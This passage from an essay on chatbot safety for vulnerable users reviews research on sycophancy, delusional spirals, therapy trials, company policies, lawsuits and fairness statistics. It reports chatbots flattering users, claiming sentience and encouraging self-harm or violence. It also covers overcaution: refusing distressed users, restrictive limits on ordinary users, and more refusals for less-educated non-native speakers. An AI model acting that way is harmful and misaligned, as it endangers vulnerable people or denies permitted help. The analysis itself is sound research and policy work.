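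### Delusion, self-harm and dependence

Sycophancy can strengthen a false belief even if every statement the chatbot makes is true. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she has made a great discovery in physics, and the chatbot keeps finding true points in its favour. If each point doubles her odds, she will be 78 per cent confident after five and 99 per cent confident after ten. Her mistake is to treat the points as a fair sample of the evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this process formally and finds that forcing a sycophantic chatbot to be factual reduces such spirals but does not eliminate them.

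*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. Conversations lasted about twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest.

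The logs contained 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10 per cent, or about seven. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in only 17 per cent of cases. The paper mostly reports that the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases, although one passage gives the figure as 17 per cent. Either figure is alarming, and the potential victims include people who never used the chatbot.

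The study can't show how common such cases are, because many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. It also can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions, some of which might have developed anyway. 81 per cent of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. However, *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed parts of conversations from 18 users who had gone through such spirals, and found that newer chatbots still showed many of the behaviours associated with the spirals.

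Danish researchers searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, Fortune (2026) reported. Notes on 126 patients mentioned chatbots, and the researchers judged that chatbot use might have had harmful consequences for 38 of them, according to PsyPost. In 11 cases, a patient's delusions had got worse.

The share of patients harmed by chatbots is probably higher than 38 in 54,000, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. Among patients who use them, the share harmed is probably lower than 38 in 126, because doctors are more likely to write down a patient's chatbot use when it worries them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, still argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of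 how patients use these systems, says that reports of this kind cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The two positions are compatible, because a doctor can reasonably advise a patient with schizophrenia to be careful before anyone has proved causation.

The evidence on dependence has a similar weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Using the characters for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and failing friendships may lead people both to turn to a chatbot and to become unhappier.

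In a four-week experiment, researchers from OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this finding is only a correlation.

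### The people therapy trials leave out

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots that researchers built for therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested one called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Half got the chatbot immediately and the rest joined a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale for people with Therabot and by 2.63 for those waiting (*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025).

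People on the waiting list also improved, so the chatbot's own effect is about 3.5 points. Even that may be too high, since people who know they are waiting for treatment are not a perfect comparison. But many patients have no realistic alternative. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that for every available provider in the United States, there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone.

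Staff in the Therabot trial intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. That is about one safety intervention for every seven people given the chatbot. At the same rate, a million users with similar conditions would need more than 140,000 safety interventions, and most commercial chatbots have no one to make them. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

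Results from other trials are mixed. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, combined ten trials with 1,301 adults. The chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, but made no clear difference to anxiety. Only two of the ten chatbots generated their own replies, as ChatGPT does, and the other eight chose from prepared ones. Prepared replies can be unhelpful, but they are unlikely to encourage a user's delusions.

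Averages from such trials can also hide harm, because the trials often leave out the people most at risk. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, another review of trials, excluded children under 14, people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders. Researchers have good ethical reasons to leave these people out, but a benefit measured without them is little evidence of whether the chatbot is safe for them. The same problem arose in medicine when researchers excluded children and pregnant women from studies to protect them.

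*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, found that the app improved students' positive feelings and reduced their loneliness. The trial also checked whether these benefits varied with students' mental health at the start, and found no significant difference. This is encouraging, although a trial with only a few severely ill students could easily miss harm to them.

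Many trials of mental health chatbots would not have detected serious harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that only two of the studies it reviewed reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and that none defined the term. Drug trials routinely report side effects as well as average benefits, and there is no obvious reason to hold trials of therapy chatbots to a lower standard.

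### What each position would require

Under Vision Zero, a death that follows a chatbot conversation is a reason to examine the design, whoever else is to blame. Investigators would read the conversation to find out what would have changed its course. They might ask why the chatbot kept talking for six hours, why it told the user it loved them, or why it had no record of a warning sign from the day before. The developer would then have to fix the fault for all users, as a road authority would install a barrier after a head-on crash.

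The analogy is imperfect because engineers can measure how much force a body tolerates, but nobody knows how much flattery a person with bipolar disorder can tolerate. A suicide also has many causes, and it may be impossible to say whether a different reply from the chatbot would have prevented it. Investigators could still find faults in the reply, and developers could fix them without proving that they caused the death, just as an airline doesn't need to prove that a broken instrument caused a crash before repairing it.

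The harder problem for Vision Zero is deciding which deaths to count. Roads aren't expected to prevent deaths unrelated to traffic, but a chatbot can talk someone out of suicide as well as into it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million distressed people use a chatbot for a year and its developer can choose among three policies.

| Policy | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net deaths prevented |
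|---|---|---|---|
| No special safeguards | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Talk carefully and refer to human help | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Refuse to discuss suicide | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A developer that looked only at the deaths its chatbot caused would make it refuse to discuss suicide. Refusing would cause two fewer deaths than careful conversation but prevent 13 fewer, so 11 more people would die. It might also protect the developer best in court, since a family is more likely to sue over what a chatbot said than over its ending the conversation. To avoid this result, Vision Zero would have to treat the deaths a chatbot fails to prevent as failures, along with the deaths it causes.

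Cost-benefit analysis clearly favours careful conversation, which on balance prevents six more deaths than having no safeguards. That benefit is worth about $85 million at the American value of a statistical life. An analyst would also count effects less serious than death, such as milder depression, lost friendships and time saved at work. If the benefits were large enough, and safeguards were expensive or annoyed enough people, the analyst might approve the chatbot even without safeguards.

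Whether a chatbot meets a limit on individual risk depends on which users die. Suppose that all the deaths it causes are among 50,000 users with severe delusions or depression, and all the deaths it prevents would have been among other users. Without safeguards, each of the 50,000 has a yearly risk of 12 in 50,000, or 2.4 in 10,000, which is above the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Careful conversation reduces the risk to 0.8 in 10,000, and refusal reduces it to 0.4 in 10,000. Both would meet the limit, so the developer could choose careful conversation because it saves more lives.

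The case is different if chatbots help and harm the same people. A user in crisis has little reason to object beforehand to a chatbot that lowers her overall risk of death, though her family may still have a complaint if it later gives her terrible advice. The pedestrians in the invented town, by contrast, took on extra risk for somebody else's benefit. Whether chatbots are more like the town or a risky medicine is largely an empirical question, and nobody has the data to answer it yet.

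Even a rare failure matters for someone who returns often. Suppose a user writes about suicide once a week, and each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a dangerous reply. Over a year, her chance of receiving at least one is about 5 per cent. If 1.5 million people each sent one such message a week, they would receive about 1,500 dangerous replies every week. Nobody knows how many of those replies would lead to an injury.

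### What protection costs other users

OpenAI estimates that about one in 667 ChatGPT users shows signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A restriction on everyone therefore affects about 666 other people for each of these users. The chatbot may refuse to help a novelist write about a character's suicide, or it may give a helpline number to a bereaved father who wants to talk about his son.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said better tools would now allow OpenAI to relax most of the restrictions safely. The company had a commercial reason to relax them, but the restrictions did make ChatGPT worse for many users.

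One way to reduce the conflict is to act only when there are signs of danger. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower models that follow safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also worked with clinicians to improve the replies. On a set of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated model met OpenAI's standards 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9 per cent doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of the replies they judged.

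Danger may become clear only over time. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries increased appropriate replies by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and without them.

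This is good evidence that protecting a few people doesn't have to make the product worse for everyone else. But the test measured the quality of replies, not privacy. The chatbot now keeps notes on some people's worst moments. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time, but some users might confide less if they knew about the notes.

Protecting children involves a different loss of privacy, because a company has to work out which users are children. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and gives people it thinks are under 18 a more restricted version. Adults it misclassifies can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. If 900 million of a billion users were adults and the system misclassified 2 per cent of them, 18 million adults would have to either provide that proof or use the restricted version. If it also missed 5 per cent of the 100 million minors,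 5 million of them would still get the adult version.

OpenAI could catch more minors by treating more doubtful cases as children, but it would then misclassify more adults. Altman accepted this tradeoff in September 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers and use the under-18 version when in doubt. He called the loss of privacy for adults a worthwhile compromise. The compromise seems reasonable if the adult loses a few minutes and the company deletes the photograph, but less so if a leak connects people's identities with what they told a chatbot about their marriages.

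OpenAI also treats adults and teenagers differently in an emergency. In August 2025, it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It later said that it would try to reach the parents of a teenager with suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. Telling parents can save a child's life, but a gay teenager whose parents would throw him out if they knew he was gay may stop confiding in the chatbot, even when he has no one else to confide in. A feature that OpenAI announced in 2026 will give adults more control by letting them choose in advance a trusted person for the company to notify.

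Character.AI took a blunter approach in late 2025 and ended open-ended conversations for users under 18. The company didn't have to recognise which teenagers were in danger, and the ban probably protected some of them, but it also took the service away from those who enjoyed it harmlessly. A few may have moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic asks its models to consider the conflict one message at a time. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the constitution Anthropic published for it in January 2026 suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular message in a particular setting, and choosing the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. Under this approach, some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are worth answering even if most senders mean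 harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit is large.

Suppose 10,000 people ask how much of a common painkiller is safe to take. Perhaps 9,900 have a headache or a sick child and 100 are thinking of harming themselves. Refusing would keep the answer from the 9,900 and do little to protect the 100, because the safe dose is printed on the packet. A better reply would give the safe dose, explain why nobody should exceed it and mention where to get help. If the question followed an hour of talk about hopelessness, most of the people asking it would probably be in danger, and Claude should respond to that danger first.

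Like cost-benefit analysis, this method adds up the effects on everyone, but it doesn't assume that the average sender is the one who matters. It also shares a weakness of cost-benefit analysis, because someone has to estimate the mix of senders, and vulnerable users may count for little if they are rare. The constitution partly corrects for this by saying that Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the company deploying it wants.

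The constitution also says that if an adult asks about a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be 18 or over, and Claude should adapt when there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but shouldn't guess someone's age from weak evidence. These rules protect the autonomy of most adults well, but they are harder to apply to someone in a manic episode, who may sound certain of what he wants.

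### Allegations, rulings and new laws

The best-known American case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after talking extensively with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in 2024, alleging that the product's design had contributed to his death. Character.AI denied this and argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims.

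In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling was important for families because product liability depends on whether a design was unreasonably dangerous. But the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true when deciding whether they could support a claim, and she did not find that Character.AI had caused the boy's death.

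No court will now decide that in Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states, without publishing the terms. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and a company may settle even a weak claim to avoid an expensive trial. Settling compensates the family but leaves other developers without a ruling on which design choices were unreasonable.

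Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that it will keep operating while it looks for a buyer, and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety and privacy. They alleged that the company had marketed its product as harmless entertainment while knowing that it posed serious risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

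The bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits to protect vulnerable people. Damages can make a company pay for harm that its design choices cause, which gives it a reason to make better ones. But a company without enough money can't pay in full, and a new owner might keep the characters and user data without having learned anything from the deaths.

OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility. According to PolitiFact, the company said he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms, which forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional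 replies.

OpenAI's point about earlier risk factors is the stronger part of its defence, because they are relevant to whether the chatbot caused the death. Its rule against using ChatGPT for suicide is a poor safeguard for suicidal teenagers, who are likely to break it.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps against sexually explicit material and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

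The law requires procedures but doesn't set a maximum level of harm. A count of referrals shows how often the safeguard operated, but not how often it failed to operate when it should have. The duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, which gives operators some reason not to find out. Unlike the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, the law doesn't identify adults at special risk, although its rules on suicide protect users of all ages.

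On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or certain other dangers. Newsom said such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because almost any chatbot that can talk freely could foreseeably say something dangerous. Supporters could reply that a company shouldn't offer children a product it can't make safe for them.

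Other proposals would create a general duty of care. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers for failing to take reasonable care in design or failing to warn of dangers. American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and severity of the harm it would prevent. Such a duty is therefore closer to cost-benefit analysis than to Vision Zero. But negligence law also helps fragile people, because someone who carelessly injures another must pay for the full injury even if a stronger person would have been hurt less.

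A flexible duty can cover dangers that legislators haven't thought of. But its vagueness may lead companies to refuse too much, since they would be liable for a harmful conversation but seldom for preventing a helpful one. A court could reduce this problem by also treating a refusal that abandons someone in crisis as a possible failure of care.

A separate bill, the GUARD Act of October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this would force everyone to prove their identity to talk to a chatbot and would cut teenagers off from useful tools. Age verification would affect adults who are in no danger and would not help adults in crisis. A duty to respond well to signs of crisis would cover suicidal users of any age without requiring them to show identification.

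## How to measure safety for a small group, and the danger of levelling down

A duty to respond well to people in crisis, or a limit on their risk, is useful only if someone can check whether a chatbot meets it. That is hard when it protects few people and the harm is rare. The choice of measure also matters, because developers will try to score well on it, and some fairness measures improve when a system gets worse.

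### What a clean record proves

Suppose researchers send a chatbot 520 dangerous requests and it never gives a harmful reply. The chatbot might always be safe, or it might fail once in a thousand requests and by chance not have failed in this test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − *p*)^N. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is lower still at higher failure rates. So if no harm occurs in N independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three.

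Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed to have no deaths or complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of language models. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test, this shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, which would lower that limit to about 1 in 700. Kaur still defends such tests for common harms, since about 300 prompts can rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent.

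Rare harms require far more conversations to measure. To show that a chatbot seriously harms one group in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations from that group with no harm in any of them. If the group supplies 1 in 1,000 conversations, the developer needs about 300 million in all. The largest services have that many, but checking the group's 300,000 at a minute each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If the developer couldn't tell which conversations came from the group, checking all 300 million would take 5 million hours.

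Even a good product would often fail this test. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 200,000, half the limit, the chance of seeing no harm in 300,000 conversations would be only about 22 per cent. A single harmful conversation would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 63,000, which is above the limit. A regulator who demanded proof for every small group would therefore reject many systems that were safe enough. But if the regulator accepted a clean record from a few hundred tests, many unsafe systems would also be approved. The British government considered a similar problem when it decided against a numerical target for driverless cars.

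The trials also have to be independent, which a hundred conversations with the same person are not. If a chatbot handles one of that person's bad nights well, it will probably handle the next one well too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar one person's trials are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the 300,000 conversations came from 3,000 people with 100 each. If ρ is 0.1, they count as only about 27,500 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 9,000. If ρ is 1, they count as 3,000 trials, one for each person.

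Nobody can estimate ρ from a record with no harm in it. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* studied young children who had repeated dental treatments without any related harm, so it calculated the bound with ρ set to 0, 0.5 and 1. AI developers could do the same.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if nobody looked hard for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed people. A reviewer who reads only the conversation won't learn that the user hurt himself three weeks later. Test prompts may also differ from what people write. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries and found that the prompts bore little similarity to the queries. Unless there is reason to think that vulnerable users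 write like the test prompts, a perfect score puts no upper limit on how often those users come to harm.

One way to learn more from fewer trials is to use better tests. Kaur describes a testing campaign that would find a fault in 90 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly find one in 10 per cent of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Getting the same increase from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. For a small group, a campaign might mean clinicians spending days playing a suicidal teenager. The figures are illustrative, and a whole campaign counts as one trial however many messages it includes. Even so, a campaign seems a much better use of a clinician's time than reading 300,000 ordinary conversations.

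The other way is to use what researchers already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A chatbot's long safe record with adults is some evidence about its safety for teenagers, but using that evidence means assuming that teenagers resemble adults in the relevant way, which is often what is in doubt.

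### Scores for the group that does worst

A worst-group measure is a test score or harm rate reported for the group that does worst, instead of for everyone together. In the invented town, this measure favours System B, even though System A leaves fewer people injured. Drug safety researchers already break results down in a similar way. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) recommend reporting side effects separately for groups that react differently to a drug, because the average can hide the difference.

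The clearest example in driving is the detection of child pedestrians. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight programs that detect pedestrians in street photographs. On average, the programs missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults. The average gaps by sex and skin tone were small, although at night most of the programs missed women more often than men. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that such programs did worse on children. A likely reason is that children take up less of the image.

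An overall score would barely show the problem, because only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled were children. The programs missed about 24 per cent of these pedestrians, and that figure would have risen only to 26 per cent if the programs had missed every child.

These were research programs working on single photographs. A car like Waymo's also uses radar and laser sensors and sees a pedestrian many times a second, so it won't miss two children in five. But Li and colleagues also made the test easier by leaving out pedestrians who were largely hidden. That excludes cases like the Santa Monica crash, where a child stepped out from behind a parked car.

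Age may not be the most useful way to divide pedestrians. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 195,000 pedestrians and found that detectors did worse on people who had their legs together or their arms straight, or who were side-on to the camera. People were harder to detect when their legs and ankles were hidden than when their head was. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, but no list of protected groups would include them.

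Language models can also serve some groups worse than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave three models the same factual questions with different short biographies of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11 per cent of the questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with under 4 per cent when there was no biography. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures are out of date, but the method needs few resources and developers could repeat it for every release.

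A reply can also be equally accurate for everyone but more dangerous for some. Advice to eat 1,200 calories a day may suit one user and harm another who has an eating disorder. Kempermann and colleagues studied this in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025), using advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators rated identical answers with and without knowing the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 out of 7 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) when evaluators knew the circumstances. Adding the details that people said they would normally mention to a chatbot did not significantly improve the scores. Safety tests that leave out who is asking may therefore overstate how safe a model is for the people most at risk.

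Small numbers make such comparisons unreliable. *PresenceBench* (2026) tested whether language models adapt to a user's state. Models following the policy the researchers considered correct fell below a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 for models without it. This sixfold difference could easily be chance, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 16 percentage points. The paper rightly treats it as a result to investigate further.

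Comparing many groups makes chance results more likely. Suppose a model fails 1 per cent of the time for every group, and researchers test it 500 times on each of 20 groups. They should expect five failures per group, but there is about a three in four chance that at least one group will have nine or more. Someone who looked only at the worst group would think the model had a serious problem there. Luck can also make a dangerous system look safe for one group among many. To be 95 per cent confident about all 20 groups at once, a developer would need to use a bound of about 6/N for each instead of 3/N, so reaching the same bound would take twice as many trials.

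### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can use a worst-group measure in training as well as in testing. A model learns by adjusting its internal settings, θ, to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

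θ* = arg min over θ of [ max over *g* of L_*g*(θ) ]

Here L_*g*(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group *g*. Suppose 99 per cent of examples come from one group and 1 per cent from another. A model with a loss of 0.10 on the larger group and 0.90 on the smaller has an average loss of 0.108, while a model with losses of 0.15 and 0.30 has an average of about 0.15. The first model is better under ordinary training because its average loss is lower. Group DRO in effect applies maximin to groups of examples, so under it the second model is better, because its highest group loss is 0.30 rather than 0.90.

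Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three tasks in which a clue usually gives the right answer but sometimes misleads. In the first, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Another task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. The third was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, where words like "never" usually signal a contradiction.

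| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group gained a great deal and average accuracy fell only slightly, but in the bird task that fall more than doubled the average error rate, from 3 per cent to 6.5 per cent. This matters little when the task is classifying birds. If the errors were missed pedestrians, the town would have to decide whether the gain for a small group was worth more misses overall.

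Group DRO initially made little or no difference on two of the three tasks. Large models can memorise their training examples, so they scored almost perfectly on every group in training, which left the method with no worst group to improve. The failures appeared only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by stopping training early or penalising complicated solutions, so the models could no longer memorise everything.

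Simpler methods have since done about as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of examples from each group was often enough. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing among finished models than for training them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. On average, this closed about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, using group labels for only a small set of examples. Having some good data about the small group therefore seems to matter more than the particular formula.

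Good data may be hardest to get for the people who need protection most. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that group DRO works badly when one group's labels contain many more errors than the others', because the model may learn the errors. For example, the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to distressed users often disagreed. Training a model to minimise its loss on those conversations might focus mostly on cases where experts can't agree on the right answer.

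### Equality by making things worse

Many fairness measures are based on the gap between groups instead of the worst group's score. Three of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested show how much this choice matters.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |

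Of the eight detectors, Cascade RCNN has the lowest overall miss rate, Faster RCNN has the lowest miss rate for children, and CSP has the smallest gap between children and adults. The first two differ by only about three missed children. But choosing the detector with the smallest gap would mean using CSP, which misses half the children and more than a third of the adults.

Levelling down means making groups more equal by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods routinely do this. In their example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first marks more of the uncertain cases among Black patients as high risk. This catches more cancers but causes some false alarms,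 which are much less harmful than missed cancers. Eventually, going further would cause too many false alarms, and a gap remains. The developer can still close it by changing some white patients from high risk to low risk, even though the system had marked them correctly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 1,000 patients who will develop cancer.

| | White patients' cancers found | Black patients' cancers found | Gap | Lowest group |
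|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 900 | 700 | 200 | 700 |
| Improved for Black patients | 900 | 800 | 100 | 800 |
| Equalised | 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The last step misses 100 more cancers and finds none that the system would otherwise have missed. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a developer usually looks for the most accurate system that treats the groups equally. The way to do that with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain predictions in both groups, moving them up in one group and down in the other. Raising Black patients to 900 would mean overriding more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

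Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the tutorial code of a popular fairness toolkit, and results got worse for the better-served group under all three fairness measures they tried. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the gap between groups by finding fewer true cases in every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell whether it shrank because results improved for one group or got worse for another.

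Levelling down is even easier with chatbots. If a regulator required chatbots to give teenagers and adults equally good mental health advice, a company could comply by making its chatbot refuse to advise either group.

Levelling down can occasionally be defensible. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had ruled on a challenge to same-sex marriage. Supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as a temporary step towards equal rights. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly hold back a system's performance to force improvements for the group it serves badly. This might be reasonable for a product people can do without for a while, but later improvements don't help a patient whose cancer goes undetected in the meantime.

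Maximin doesn't require levelling down, but it doesn't rule it out either. In the cancer example, equalising leaves the lowest group at 800, so maximin ranks the last two rows as equal. An extra rule can break the tie by comparing the next-worst group whenever the worst-off do equally well. That would rank the improved system above the equalised one, but it wouldn't solve a more serious problem. If some further change found 801 cancers in each group, maximin would rank it above the improved system's 900 and 800, and 99 white patients would lose an early diagnosis so that one Black patient could gain one. This isn't levelling down, because somebody benefits, but few people would accept it.

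Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints" instead. The developer sets a level that every group must reach, such as finding 80 per cent of cancers, and then chooses the most accurate system that meets it. Making the better-served group worse off doesn't bring the other group any closer to that level, so the developer gains nothing by doing only that. As the required minimum increased in a demonstration with census data, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. The demonstration tested the system on its training data, so results on new data would be less tidy.

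This standard applies the third position to groups, setting a limit first and comparing totals afterwards, and it has the same weaknesses. Someone has to choose the number, and a group just above the minimum has no further claim, even if others do far better. The standard alone wouldn't stop a developer from letting a well-served group's results fall to 80 per cent to save money, so regulators would also have to ask for a reason whenever any group's results got worse.

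A minimum standard must also measure the right thing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American system that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients had lower costs for the same illnesses because they had worse access to care, so the system underestimated their needs even though its developers had worried about bias. Setting a minimum rate of helpline referrals for a chatbot would be a similar mistake, because the chatbot could meet it by giving everyone a telephone number and ending the conversation. A better standard would measure the share of replies that help and count unnecessary refusals as failures.

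### Choosing the groups and finding the people in them

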